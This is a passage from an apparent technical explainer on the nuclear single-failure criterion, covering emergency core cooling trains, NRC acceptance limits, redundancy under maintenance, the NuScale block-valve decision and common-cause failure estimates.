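and the plant passes for event $e$ if

$$\max_{p,\,f}\; R\big(e,\,W(e,p,f)\big) \le R_{\text{limit}}$$

where $R$ is the quantity under test, for instance the highest temperature of the cladding.

A plant has thousands of components, so engineers don't run a full accident simulation for each. They tabulate how each component can fail and what other equipment each failure would disable. Many failures have the same effect. For example, the failure of a generator, a switchboard or a battery can disable the same safety train, so one simulation may cover all three.

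### Losing the grid

Criteria 34, 35, 38, 41 and 44 each require the system to do its job despite a single failure, both on the plant's own generators with the grid lost and on the grid with the generators unavailable. Chapter 8 of NRC's *Standard Review Plan* directs reviewers to check that the onsite supply can handle design-basis events after the loss of offsite power and a single failure in the onsite system. NRC's *CCF Criteria Summary*, a table of rules for failures in control systems, likewise combines a single malfunction with loss of offsite power in each anticipated occurrence or accident.

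The grid is not classed as safety-related, and the accident can disturb it. When a 1,000 MW plant shuts down suddenly, the region loses that supply just as the plant starts to draw power for its pumps. Losing the grid also delays the pumps, even if every generator works. A diesel generator typically needs about ten seconds to reach speed, and the control system then connects the large pumps one after another to avoid overloading the generator.

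The case without grid power is usually more severe, but not always. With the grid available, the main coolant pumps can keep running, and after a small break they can push more water out through the hole, so the analyst has to calculate both cases.

### Failures that no test can reveal

Two standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers set out the method for electrical equipment and controls. IEEE 603 contains the criterion, which requires safety systems to work despite any single detectable failure combined with every identifiable failure that tests and alarms cannot detect and all the failures that cause or result from the event. IEEE 379 explains how to apply it, and the current edition, IEEE (2014), has an annex with examples of undetectable failures. The American Nuclear Society's counterpart for pumps, valves and pipes, *Single failure criteria for light water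 reactor safety-related fluid systems* (1981), is now inactive.

Suppose two relay contacts are wired in series on a line whose current holds up the control rods, so that opening either contact drops the rods. Once a month, technicians open both contacts together and check that the current stops. If one contact has welded shut, the test still passes because the other breaks the circuit. The analyst must therefore assume that one contact is already welded and that the other then fails as the single failure, so the line does not trip. The designer can add a second line, or the owner can have technicians test the contacts one at a time. Testing them separately makes a weld detectable, so the analyst no longer has to assume one in addition to the single failure.

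The rule rests on the time for which a hidden fault can persist. Suppose a contact welds shut on average once in a million hours. If a monthly test would reveal the weld, the chance of finding the contact welded at a random moment is about 0.04%. If no test can reveal it, the chance after 40 years is

$$1-e^{-350{,}000/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 30\%$$

Assuming one more independent failure would leave out a fault this likely, so the standard treats it as part of the plant's starting condition.

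### A large pipe break with two trains and with four

Suppose a cold leg breaks clean through in a pressurized-water reactor with four loops. Each loop is a pipe circuit that carries hot coolant from the reactor vessel to a steam generator and back, and the cold leg is the part that returns the cooled water to the vessel. Most of the coolant escapes in about half a minute. Accumulators, which are tanks of water under nitrogen pressure, empty into the cold legs without electricity, but they soon run out. Electric pumps then have to keep the core supplied.

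The plant has two emergency cooling trains, and each can supply all the water the core needs. Train A injects only into loop 1 and train B only into loop 2. The analyst assumes the pipe breaks in loop 1, so train A's water spills out through the break onto the containment floor. The analyst also assumes that offsite power is lost and that train B's diesel generator fails. No pumped water then reaches the core, although only one component has failed independently of the accident.

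Criterion 35 requires "suitable interconnections" as well as redundancy, because a train that feeds all four loops loses only part of its flow through a break in one of them. With an even split, three quarters of train A's water still reaches the vessel after train B has lost its generator. Each train must therefore be able to deliver 1/0.75, or about 133%, of the flow the core needs. The real split is worse than even, because water flows more easily toward an open pipe than into a pressurized one. If 30% of the water escaped, each train would need to deliver 143%. Shared pipes let one leak affect both trains, so the criterion also requires leak detection and isolation.

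Another design uses four half-capacity trains, each feeding its own loop. The core loses one train to the break and another to the generator failure, and the remaining two supply exactly what it needs.

| Arrangement | Installed capacity | Lost through the break | Lost with the generator | Reaches the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 100% trains, one loop each | 200% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two 100% trains, each feeding four loops evenly | 200% | 25% | 100% | 75% |
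| Two 133% trains, each feeding four loops evenly | 267% | 33% | 133% | 100% |
| Four 50% trains, one loop each | 200% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The last row assumes that each of the four trains has its own generator. If each generator powered two trains, one generator failure would disable both. With a third train's water running out of the break, only one half-capacity train would remain. The design in that row also has no spare train, so if one were already out for maintenance, the break and a single failure would leave the core with half the flow it needs.

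### The limits for the fuel

The result of the pipe-break calculation has to meet the five requirements of section 50.46, reproduced in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*:

- The cladding may not get hotter than 2,200°F.
- Oxidation may nowhere consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness. For a typical tube wall of 0.57 mm, that is about 0.1 mm.
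- The reaction of cladding with steam may produce no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. In a core with 20 tonnes of such cladding, this comes to about 9 kg.
- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
- After the initial success, cooling must continue for as long as the decay heat requires.

The temperature and oxidation limits keep the cladding from becoming so brittle that it shatters when cold water reaches it. Above about 2,200°F, the reaction between zirconium and steam also speeds up and adds heat.

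An applicant can calculate the result in two ways. It can model the accident realistically, estimate the uncertainty, and show a high probability that the fuel stays within the limits, or it can use the assumptions prescribed in Appendix K. The NRC allowed the realistic method in its 1988 amendment, but noted in 2000 that most evaluations still relied on Appendix K.

The single-failure rule in Appendix K, as given in eCFR's *ECCS Evaluation Models*, requires applicants to analyze how the emergency cooling equipment could fail and then base the accident calculation only on the equipment available "after the most damaging single failure". Other required assumptions are also severe. The reactor is normally assumed to have been running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for measurement error, and the decay heat of the fission products is set at 1.2 times a 1971 standard. Together these put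 decay heat about 22% above the standard curve. After a cold-leg break, steam rushing out of the vessel can carry emergency water away with it, so the analyst must subtract all the water injected during this period, even into unbroken loops.

Applicants using the realistic route don't escape the single failure, because section 50.46 implements Criterion 35, which contains it.

These limits date from 1974. In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements and Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, McCree (2016) sent the Commission a draft final rule to replace them, but the 1974 limits were still in force in July 2026. According to the NRC, the July 2026 proposal would add requirements for fuel that breaks into fragments and spills out of split cladding, a concern with fuel that stays longer in the reactor.

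### Why the worst failure changes with the limit

A pipe break threatens both the fuel and the containment, and the worst single failure for one may not be the worst for the other. Steam from the break raises the pressure in the containment. The worst failure for the containment is often the loss of a generator, because that stops one train of the sprays and coolers that condense the steam.

The fuel, however, cools better when containment pressure is higher. As the vessel refills, a column of water in the downcomer, the gap between the vessel wall and the core, pushes water up into the core. Steam from the hot fuel has to get out of the way by flowing through the loops and out of the break. For a given push $\Delta p$, the flow of steam $\dot m$ depends on its density $\rho$:

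$$\Delta p \propto \frac{\dot m^2}{\rho} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \dot m \propto \sqrt{\rho}$$

Saturated steam has a density of about 1.65 kg per cubic meter at 3 bar (three times atmospheric pressure) and 1.13 at 2 bar. If the containment cooling works so well that the pressure falls from 3 bar to 2, a simple estimate is that about 17% less steam can escape, so the water rises more slowly and the cladding gets hotter.

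Losing one injection pump while both generators and all the containment sprays keep working could be worse for the fuel than losing a generator. Appendix K requires the containment pressure calculation to include every installed pressure-reducing system, so an analyst who takes a generator failure as the worst case for the pumps must still run the sprays that the generator would have powered. No real plant could be in that state, but both assumptions raise the calculated temperature. Even a case with no failure can be the worst for the fuel, because the extra cold water that spills from the break also condenses steam and lowers the pressure.

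The same thing happens in other accidents. In a steam generator tube rupture, reactor coolant leaks through a broken tube into the steam system, where a relief valve can release it to the air. The typical worst failures are listed below.

| Event | Limit under test | Typical worst failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam pipe break | Fuel damage if the chain reaction restarts | One injection train | Less boron, which absorbs neutrons, reaches the core |
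| Steam pipe break inside the containment | Containment pressure | A steam or feedwater isolation valve that stays open | More steam enters the containment |
| Steam generator tube rupture | Dose outside the plant | A relief valve that sticks open on the damaged steam generator | Radioactive steam escapes directly |
| Steam generator tube rupture | Water filling the steam generator | A feedwater valve that sticks open | Water can reach steam pipes not built to carry it |

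### Errors in the analysis, and how reviewers find them

A common mistake is to count equipment already assumed lost as the single failure. An applicant may treat the train whose water spills through the break as the failed one, or count the loss of the grid as the failure and then credit all the generators. The reviewer can catch this by listing every piece of equipment that is unavailable in the worst case, with the reason. Exactly one item, along with any equipment lost as a consequence, should be listed because the analyst chose to fail it. If no item was chosen this way, the applicant has to show that the case without a single failure is the worst.

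Other errors come from not tracing a failure's consequences far enough. To catch these, the reviewer traces each train back from its pump through the breaker, switchboard, battery, cooling water and room ventilation, and lists what the train depends on. If an item is on both trains' lists, its failure may stop both. In 1986 the NRC warned owners about such a case. When reactor pressure is too high for a pump to push water in, the pump needs a small return line to keep water moving through it, or it overheats. At some plants several emergency pumps shared one return line, and an air-operated valve on that line could close and put all of them at risk.

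Analysts may also mistakenly consider only equipment that fails to act. *International Context Regarding Application Of Single Failure Criterion (SCF) For New Reactors* (Bašić and Vrbanić, 2016) quotes the IAEA's requirement that spurious action count as a mode of failure. For example, if a valve on the one pipe that connects both trains to their water tank closes by itself, neither train has water. A table of failures to open would miss this, because the valve is already open and does not need to move in an accident. Reviewers therefore look at both positions of every powered valve. For some of these valves, NRC staff accept disconnecting the power during operation so that no stray signal can move them. Operators then have to restore power before they can use the valve, and the analysis must allow time for this.

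If the fuel and containment calculations both assume the same single failure, the reviewer has reason to ask whether the applicant looked for the worst case for each limit or copied it from one report to the other. Comparing the analysis with the plant's test records can reveal other errors. A pump may deliver less in its periodic test than the calculation assumes, or a test may check only one of two contacts, leaving hidden a failure that the applicant called detectable.

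Errors in the computer model, or in the way an applicant uses it, can surface years after the license is issued. Section 50.46 requires owners to estimate how much each error changes the calculated cladding temperature and to report it at least once a year. If the change exceeds 50°F, the report is due within 30 days, with a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Owners must add up changes without regard to sign, so one error of +30°F and another of −30°F count as 60°F, even though the calculated temperature stays the same. This keeps errors that cancel from hiding a poor model. The margin can be small, as at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where the calculated peak temperature in 2007 was 2,110°F, 90°F below the limit. The NRC can restrict a reactor's operation if its cooling evaluation does not meet the rule.

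The July 2026 proposal would shift some of this checking to the owners. They could change certain calculation methods without prior NRC review if they adopt an acceptable program for verifying the software, comparing its results with experiments and estimating its uncertainty. Such a program can find a faulty heat-transfer formula, but it would not necessarily show that an owner had chosen the wrong single failure, because a valid model would calculate that case just as accurately.

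## How many trains are enough, and which parts may be assumed to work

The single-failure analysis starts by assuming that every credited train is ready to run, but in practice a pump is sometimes out of service for maintenance. If the analysis must also allow for this, the applicant may have to add another train. The applicant can avoid duplicating a part if the regulator agrees that the analysis may assume it will work.

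### Repairs use up the spare

N is the number of trains that a task needs. An N+1 system has one more, so it can still do the task after a single failure. While one train is being repaired, the others can do the task only if none of them fails. US rules rely on operating limits in the license to restrict how long a train may be out of service, typically to 72 hours for an emergency cooling train, rather than requiring the applicant to assume a failure during the repair. During that time, the plant runs with a system that would not pass the single-failure test.

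A rough calculation shows why the limit has to be short. Basic and Vrbanic (2015), in *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a study for Canada's nuclear regulator, give a rule of thumb for how often a train fails when the plant needs it: about once in 100 demands if an electric motor drives the pump, and once in 10 if a steam turbine does. Suppose an accident that needs the system happens once in 1,000 reactor-years. The chance that it happens during a 72-hour repair and that the remaining motor-driven train then fails is

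$$10^{-3}\times\frac{72}{8760}\times10^{-2}\approx 8\times10^{-8}$$

If both trains are ready all year and fail independently, the yearly chance of an accident with no cooling is $10^{-3}\times10^{-2}\times10^{-2}=10^{-7}$. A three-day repair of one train adds about 80% of that yearly risk, and a month-long repair adds about eight times that risk.

In 1983 an NRC task group acknowledged that the agency had used engineering judgment to set its original limits on how long equipment could be out of service. The group wanted judgment to remain the main basis, with risk assessments as an aid. Since the mid-1980s the agency has approved changes to operating limits that rest partly on such assessments. Its maintenance rule also requires owners to assess the risk of the particular combination of equipment that is out of service, because two outages that are tolerable separately can be dangerous together.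 For example, if a generator on train A and a pump on train B are out of service at the same time, neither train works after a loss of the grid.

### Half-size and full-size trains

An N+2 system has two more trains than the task needs, so it can lose one to a failure while another is under repair. Whether a system is N+1 or N+2 depends on the capacity of its trains as well as their number, so if each train supplies half the required flow, N is two.

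The table below shows the share of the required flow that reaches the core if each train has its own generator and feeds only its own loop. As in the pipe-break analysis, a train that feeds the broken loop loses all its water through the break.

| Trains | Type | Single failure | Single failure, plus one train in repair or spilling through the break | Single failure, plus one train in repair and another spilling |
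|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 50% | N | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Two of 100% | N+1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three of 50% | N+1 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Three of 100% | N+2 | 200% | 100% | 0% |
| Four of 50% | N+2 | 150% | 100% | 50% |
| Four of 100% | N+3 | 300% | 200% | 100% |

Four full-size trains are the only arrangement that delivers enough water in every column. The EPR, the French-German reactor that Finland chose for its Olkiluoto 3 unit, has four emergency injection trains for roughly this reason: one can lose its water through the break, one can fail and one can be under repair. Designers can reduce the loss through the break by letting each train feed all the loops, but this does not help a two-train plant with one train under repair, because a single failure then stops the only train left.

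Four half-size trains have the same total pump capacity as two full-size ones, but the owner has to buy four generators and keep four sets of cables and sensors apart. In return, repairs disrupt the plant's protection much less. If failures are independent and occur at the 1-in-100 rate used above, the chance of too little flow in an accident that spills no train's water is as follows:

| Trains | All trains ready | One train in repair |
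|---|---|---|
| Two of 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Three of 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Four of 50% | 4 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

Four half-size trains do slightly worse than three full-size ones because two of the four have to work. The real chance of failure would be higher for any of these arrangements if one cause could stop identical trains together, and the effect would be greatest on systems with the most trains.

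A spare train can also repay its cost, because the owner can finish a long repair while the reactor keeps producing electricity to sell. A cheaper compromise, common in many countries, is to add spares only for the active parts that need the most maintenance, such as pumps and valves.

### What different regulators require

An IAEA guide on the single-failure criterion, since withdrawn, allowed short repairs that left a system without a spare. During longer repairs, the system had to survive a single failure, or another available system had to be able to take over. By 2015 nothing had replaced the guide, although Canada's rules still referred to it.

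| Rules | What must work while a train is in repair | How long the repair may take |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The remaining trains, with no further failure assumed | A fixed limit, originally based on judgment and now partly on risk assessment |
| Finland | Decay heat removal must survive a further failure (N+2) | Owners must use risk assessment to set the limit |
| Canada | The equipment must survive a further failure in the worst permitted configuration, with some exceptions | A reliability argument must support the time, with no numerical target |
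| IAEA | Long repairs need a spare or another system, according to the withdrawn guide | Risk assessment, though other information may justify a shorter time |

Finland's regulator, STUK, applies N+2 to the systems that remove decay heat after an accident, and these must also run for 72 hours without outside help. For the more frequent events, Finland also requires a backup system that removes the heat by a different principle. The backup needs only N+1 and may meet looser limits, but if it can meet the normal limits, the owner may count it toward N+2. British guidance has a similar effect to N+2 because it combines the worst outage that the operating rules permit with a single failure. Germany, which closed its last reactors in April 2023, also combined a single failure with maintenance in its rules, and its later pressurized-water reactors had four half-size trains.

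Canada's requirement is strict in principle, but it lists several grounds for an exception during testing and maintenance. An owner may seek one if a second, independent system can do the whole job, or if the work can be finished before the plant would need the function. Spent fuel pool cooling is an example of the second case, because the water takes a long time to heat up. Other grounds cover equipment whose loss matters little, such as control room air filters. Basic and Vrbanic recommended that the regulator write guidance on outage times and pointed to the American guides as a model.

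Designers of older Canadian reactors sought the same reliability in another way. They traditionally provided two sets of systems for each essential safety function and checked them against a probabilistic goal, according to Nie, Stretch and colleagues (2006) in *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to the Advanced CANDU Reactor (ACR)*.

The rules also differ in the unit to which they apply the criterion. American reviewers apply it to a safety system, whereas the IAEA applies it to a "safety group", meaning all the equipment that responds to a given event. The large European utilities use a similar unit in their joint requirements for new plants. Under the broader definition, a system without redundancy can be acceptable if a different system can do its work.

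### Pipes, seals and the missing rule

The General Design Criteria require designers to assume passive failures in electrical systems but leave the question open for fluid systems. They give no reason, but fluid systems pose a clear engineering problem. A sound pipe is very unlikely to burst in the first hours after an accident, and if designers had to assume that it might, two trains could not share any pipe or tank. However, emergency cooling may have to run for months, long enough for a pump seal or the packing around a valve stem to start leaking.

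NRC staff described their single-failure practice to the Commission in SECY-77-439 in August 1977. NRC's *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to NuScale Power LLC's Inadvertent Actuation* (SECY-19-0036, 2019), a later staff paper, summarizes it. For the first phase of emergency cooling, the analyst assumes the worst active failure. For the long phase, when pumps recirculate water that has collected in the containment, the analyst assumes either the worst active failure or one passive failure.

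In the 1977 paper, an active failure is a part failing to move, or moving when it should not. A passive failure is a breach in the boundary that holds the fluid, or a mechanical fault that obstructs the fluid's path. Staff thought the criterion was meant to make systems reliable by forcing designers to provide redundancy, so they did not require an analysis of every conceivable failure. They concentrated on parts with "a credible chance of failure" and left out some others because the resulting scenarios were too improbable. Choosing which parts to test therefore depends on a judgment of probability, although the test itself does not take probability into account.

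The IAEA and the association of Western European regulators let analysts leave out a passive failure only if they can justify that it is very unlikely and that the accident would not affect the part. The European utilities treat a leak as not credible for the first 24 hours after the initiating event.

### Check valves change category

A check valve lets water through in one direction only. In a common design, forward flow pushes a hinged disc open and reverse flow presses it shut, without a motor or signal. Because the disc has to move, a valve that sticks seems to fit the 1977 definition of an active failure. SECY-77-439 nevertheless gave a simple check valve that fails to move as an example of a passive failure. In 2019, staff acknowledged the apparent conflict and explained that their predecessors had a long operating record for these valves and considered the failure too unlikely to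 be credible.

The reasoning for treating check valves as passive became weaker when designers began to replace pumps with gravity. Water standing 10 meters above the reactor exerts about 1 bar of pressure, whereas a high-pressure injection pump can exert more than 100. A check valve with a corroded or sticky disc may not open under so little pressure. In SECY-94-084, a 1994 paper on passive plants, NRC staff also reported that experience suggested check valves were less reliable than engineers had expected. They proposed to treat check valves in passive safety systems as active unless the applicant could show, from test or operating data for similar valves in similar conditions, that they were about as reliable as a passive part. The Commission approved this in June 1994. In older plants, staff still normally treat check valves as passive, except those that isolate the containment.

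In another case, the failure of a moving part was classified as passive. The dispute was over whether safety valves on the cooling circuit at Exelon's Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois might stick open after passing water instead of steam. An NRC appeal panel concluded in 2016 that a failure to close again counted as passive. It relied on in-depth tests of the valves and found that the classification depends on a part's design, application and function. A company with a new kind of valve could now argue that its part should also count as passive.

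### What the NuScale valve does

The American company NuScale Power applied to the NRC at the end of 2016 to certify a small reactor that needs no pumps to cool itself after an accident. The reactor vessel stands inside a close-fitting steel containment vessel, which sits in a pool of water. Emergency cooling starts when five main valves open the reactor vessel to the containment. Steam escapes through the three vent valves and condenses on the cold containment wall, and the water returns to the core through the two recirculation valves.

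These valves must not open while the reactor is at full pressure, because the coolant would rush out. A small hydraulic mechanism on each main valve, which includes the inadvertent actuation block valve, prevents this:

1. In normal operation, pressure in a control chamber keeps the main valve closed. An electrically powered trip valve blocks the path through which the chamber could vent into the containment.
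2. An emergency signal or a loss of power opens the trip valve.
3. If reactor pressure is still high, the block valve, which sits on the same path, closes quickly. The chamber stays pressurized and the main valve stays shut.
4. Once the pressure difference between reactor and containment has fallen far enough, the block valve reopens. The chamber vents, and reactor pressure pushes the main valve open.

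The trip valves run on power from a direct-current system that NuScale did not classify as safety-related. The accident analysis therefore does not credit this system and assumes that all five trip valves open. In most of the accidents in Chapter 15 of the application, only the block valves then keep the main valves closed.

NuScale assumed that one main valve fails to open when needed, but not that a block valve fails to close. According to staff, the difference mattered most when one main valve opened by mistake at full pressure. The plant stayed within its limits if the other four block valves closed. If one did not, a second main valve would open, and the reactor would lose coolant faster and release more energy into the containment. Staff calculations indicated that the fuel might then exceed its thermal limits.

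### Why the staff and the company disagreed

NuScale argued that the block valve's closing should count as passive, or as an active function exempt from the criterion. It said that SECY-77-439 did not require reliability data and that a comparison with other valves was enough. It considered the 1994 paper irrelevant because that paper dealt with valves that had little pressure to move them, whereas a large pressure difference drives the block valve shut.

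NRC staff replied that the valve's spring resists much of that pressure, so the force alone did not make the valve reliable. The valve also had no operating history and only limited testing. It would have to close rapidly and seal fully on the first attempt after long periods in stagnant borated water. Hot water around it might also flash into steam.

Most of the dispute concerned which existing valve resembled the new one. NuScale chose the pilot valves on the steam relief valves of boiling-water reactors. Staff objected that these work in steam, have more time to act, start out closed with a good seal and are widely used. NuScale also cited a draft NRC evaluation of the American version of the EPR, which did not apply the criterion to the opening of valves that relieve excess pressure. Staff answered that the engineering code for such valves already requires spare capacity and reflects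 long experience with them.

Staff also did not accept careful design and factory qualification as proof that a part could not fail. Every safety-related part has to meet those standards, so an applicant could use the same argument to justify installing only one emergency cooling pump.

NuScale's best argument was that the scenario required a block valve failure on top of two other assumed failures. These were an initiating fault and the loss of a power supply that the owner had strong reasons to keep running, because losing it would shut the reactor down. The company also calculated that even this scenario would not cause core damage, which it defined as cladding hotter than 2,200°F. But it classed the mistaken opening of a main valve as an anticipated occurrence, for which the criteria allow no fuel damage. So even if the core would survive, the staff could be right that the fuel might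 not meet its limits.

### Three options and the Commission's decision

In April 2019 staff asked the Commission to choose a way forward and described three:

- **Option 1** would keep the criterion for active parts but allow an exception if the part was reliable and the plant rarely needed it. NuScale might, for instance, show that its power supply was very dependable.
- **Option 2** would confirm that the criterion applied. NuScale could then redo its analyses with the extra failure, change the design, or request an exemption.
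- **Option 3** would accept NuScale's request and treat the closing function as not subject to single failure.

To illustrate Option 1 with invented numbers, suppose a main valve opens by mistake once in 100 years, the power supply is lost in one of every 1,000 such events, and one of the four remaining block valves fails to close in one of every 100 demands on the group. All three would then occur together once in 10 million years. The traditional analysis cannot use this frequency because it takes the mistaken opening and the loss of power as given. NuScale found this option unattractive because it would have reopened the approach to the power supply. Staff also noted that owners of operating plants might ask for the same treatment and reclassify safety-related systems as ordinary ones.

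The staff recommended Options 1 and 2. They asked the Commission to affirm that applicants must consider the most damaging active failure unless they can show with high confidence that it is not credible. Option 3 would settle the matter fastest, but many of the staff involved thought it would weaken defense in depth. Past exceptions had been based on tests and operating experience. However, based on the risk results NuScale had reported, the staff expected that the design would still meet the Commission's goals for core damage and large releases.

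On July 2, 2019 the Commission decided, as NuScale wanted, that the accidents should be reviewed "without assuming a single active failure of the inadvertent actuation block valve to close". *Transient and Accident Analyses*, a chapter of NRC's final safety evaluation, quotes this instruction. The Commission explained that the decision was consistent with its safety goals, including those for core damage and large releases, and with its existing policy on using risk information in decisions.

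The instruction calls the failure "active", so the Commission did not need to accept the comparison with a simple check valve. It also did not grant an exemption. Staff concluded from the decision that the NRC has kept some discretion over when to apply the criterion, and they found that NuScale's emergency cooling met the requirement to withstand the most damaging single failure. Formally, the requirement therefore does not cover the valve's failure to close.

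### The case for and against the decision

The decision is easiest to defend if the purpose of the criterion is to make systems reliable. A very low risk estimate then shows that the designer has met this purpose, and adding hardware or reanalyzing rare combinations would bring little benefit. The effects of the valve's failure are also limited, because a valve that does not close leaves an extra path open for the coolant but does not stop the other emergency cooling valves from working.

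The first objection to the exception is that testing alone gives only a weak bound on the failure rate of a part with no operating record. To show with 95% confidence that a valve fails less than once in 1,000 demands, a manufacturer would need to test it about 3,000 times in realistic conditions without a failure. The single-failure criterion protects against mistakes in this kind of estimate, so an exception based on the estimate removes the protection where it is most useful. The Commission's goals also concern core damage and large releases, whereas staff had warned about fuel limits in an event that designers must expect during a plant's life. The reasons quoted in the safety evaluation do not address that warning.

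The evidence presented in 2019 better supported the staff's view that the valve did not resemble the parts exempted before. The Commission could still reasonably accept the risk, but its decision gave later applicants little guidance on how much testing a new part needs to qualify for the same exemption.

NuScale soon tried to extend the principle. In 2020 reviewers were concerned about the boron in the coolant, which helps keep the chain reaction stopped. Boron tends to stay behind when water boils, so the condensed water returning to the core could contain too little of it. NRC staff asked for calculations of slow coolant leaks that did not assume help from operators or from the normal system that replaces lost water. NuScale Power (2020) supplied calculations that it said were acceptable under deterministic rules, but complained that the NRC had "missed" an opportunity to apply the 2019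 decision. It estimated that such a leak, combined with operators failing to follow the operating limits, would occur $6\times10^{-7}$ times per year and said it would not damage the core.

NuScale also changed the design to deal with the boron problem. Greentech Media's *NuScale faces questions over nuclear reactor safety* reports that Jose March-Leuba of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected that one proposed solution needed ten valves to work without fail, which he called "10 single failure points". The committee supported approval of the design that summer, but World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reports that the committee also asked to review the qualification of the emergency cooling valves. A year earlier, the Commission had decided that the analysis could rely on the block valves to close.

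## Keeping one cause from disabling every train

The single-failure analysis assumes that when one train fails, the others still work, so a plant can pass the test for every accident on its list and still lose all its trains at once. The assumption is questionable for NuScale's five block valves, because they share a design and sit in the same borated water, and for two identical pumps that one crew maintains.

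Engineers call the loss of several trains from one shared cause a common-cause failure. The single-failure criterion catches some of these, such as the failure of a battery that feeds both trains, because a single failure includes its consequences. But tracing dependencies won't reveal that a crew packed the bearings of both pumps with the wrong grease. Neither pump's failure causes the other's, so analysts treat them as two independent failures and assume that only one occurs. IEEE 379, the guide to applying the criterion, leaves out failures due to design, manufacturing and maintenance errors because quality assurance and equipment qualification are supposed to prevent them.

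| Shared cause | How it reaches several trains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | It burns cables of different trains in one room | Browns Ferry, Alabama, 1975 |
| Flood | Water fills the low rooms where the pumps stand | Blayais, France, 1999: a storm disabled both low-pressure injection pumps at each of two reactors |
| Common support system | Trains use the same power, air or cooling water | Two pumps that one ventilation fan cools |
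| Maintenance error | A crew repeats a mistake, or forgets to reopen valves | Three Mile Island, 1979: closed valves held back all emergency feedwater for eight minutes |
| Design error | Every copy has the same flaw | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| Environment | Heat, dust, ice or debris affects all trains | Seaweed that blocks every cooling-water intake |

Shared software is a special case of design error, and the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi disabled several layers of defense as well as several trains. Both cases raise problems beyond the loss of identical pumps.

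### The beta factor

In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at the American company General Atomic, proposed a simple way to put shared causes into a risk calculation. Let $Q$ be the probability that a train fails when the plant needs it, and let $\beta$, the beta factor, be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause shared with the other trains. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every train. Two trains then fail together with probability

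$$P_2 \approx \big[(1-\beta)Q\big]^2+\beta Q$$

With $Q=0.01$ and $\beta=0.05$, the independent part is $0.0095^2\approx 0.9\times10^{-4}$ and the shared part is $5\times10^{-4}$. The total is about $5.9\times10^{-4}$, nearly six times the $10^{-4}$ that independent trains would give. A third identical train changes only the first term:

$$P_3 \approx 0.0095^3+0.0005 \approx 5.0\times10^{-4}$$

If the trains were independent, adding a third would make total failure 100 times less likely. Here they are not, so a third train cuts the probability by about 15%, and a fourth has almost no further effect.

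The shared part outweighs the independent part roughly when $\beta$ exceeds $Q$, so shared causes make up a larger share of double failures as each pump becomes more reliable. If pumps failed once in 1,000 demands instead of once in 100, shared causes would account for about 90% of double failures even with a $\beta$ of 1%.

### Estimating the shared fraction

Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the NRC. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives the current parameter estimates, based on reports from US plants for 2006 to 2020. An event counts as a common-cause failure if two or more components in one system fail or degrade within a short period, from one cause to which the others are also susceptible. Failures of equipment outside the component's defined boundary don't count.

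The basic estimate is a ratio. For a group of $m$ similar components, analysts count $n_k$, the number of failure events in which exactly $k$ of them failed from the same cause, and calculate

$$\alpha_k=\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j}$$

For a pair, $\alpha_2$ serves as the beta factor. Most events can't be counted entirely as a single, double or triple failure, so analysts divide them among these categories. If three pumps all ran poorly without quite failing, analysts might count the event as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple.

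Electric pumps that fail to start show how the estimate works. The records hold about 340 independent failures and four shared events. Adjusted to a group of two, the independent failures count as 143.1, and the shared events as 1.80 single failures and 1.35 double ones. The analysts combine these with a prior, a starting estimate from all types of equipment in 1997–2015, which has the weight of 22.4 single and 0.47 double failures. The shared fraction is

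$$\alpha_2=\frac{1.35+0.47}{1.35+0.47+143.1+1.80+22.4}\approx 1.1\%$$

The 90% uncertainty range runs from 0.2% to 2.6%, which is wide because the estimate rests on so few shared events. Other equipment differs a great deal:

| Equipment and type of failure | Shared fraction in a pair |
|---|---|
| Electric pumps that fail to start, all systems | 1.1% |
| Emergency diesel generators that fail while running | 1.4% |
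| Prior for all equipment | 2.0% (4.1% in the previous version) |
| Electric emergency feedwater pumps that fail to start | 3.7% |
| Cooling-water intake screens that extreme conditions plug | 15% |

The 5% in the worked example is thus high for an average US pump today, though not for everything a pump needs. The database also gives separate estimates for larger groups, in which a shared cause may disable only some of the components. For pumps that fail to start, a cause that stops all three in a group accounts for 0.5% of failures, and one that stops all four accounts for 0.2%. With these fractions and $Q=0.01$, the chance that every pump fails is as follows:

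| Pumps | Independent | Beta factor of 5% | US estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^{-4}$ | $5.9\times10^{-4}$ | $2.1\times10^{-4}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-6}$ | $5.0\times10^{-4}$ | $5.2\times10^{-5}$ |
| 4 | $10^{-8}$ | $5.0\times10^{-4}$ | $2.1\times10^{-5}$ |

On these figures, a third pump reduces the chance of total failure by a factor of four, far less than the factor of 100 expected if the pumps failed independently. With four pumps, total failure is about 2,000 times more likely than independence would suggest.

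Shared failures have become rarer. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 32.8 events a year for 1997–2001 and 3.3 for 2017–2020, while the number of reactors fell much less. With fewer events, the fraction is harder to estimate. For steam-driven emergency feedwater pumps that fail to start, the published 2.05% is just the prior, because the five plants with more than one such pump reported no failures at all. Ma and colleagues expect the next update, with data for 2011–2025, to use separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers and generators. On the existing data, such priors lower the estimates for pumps and generators by 10–70%.

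The fractions also deliberately exclude some dependencies. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *System and Component Descriptions, Boundaries, and Failure Modes*, analysts do not count a failure of room cooling as a failure of the pump in the room, because most risk assessments model room cooling separately. An assessment that used the 1.1% without modeling the shared cooling fan would miss that cause.

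### Defenses and how to check them

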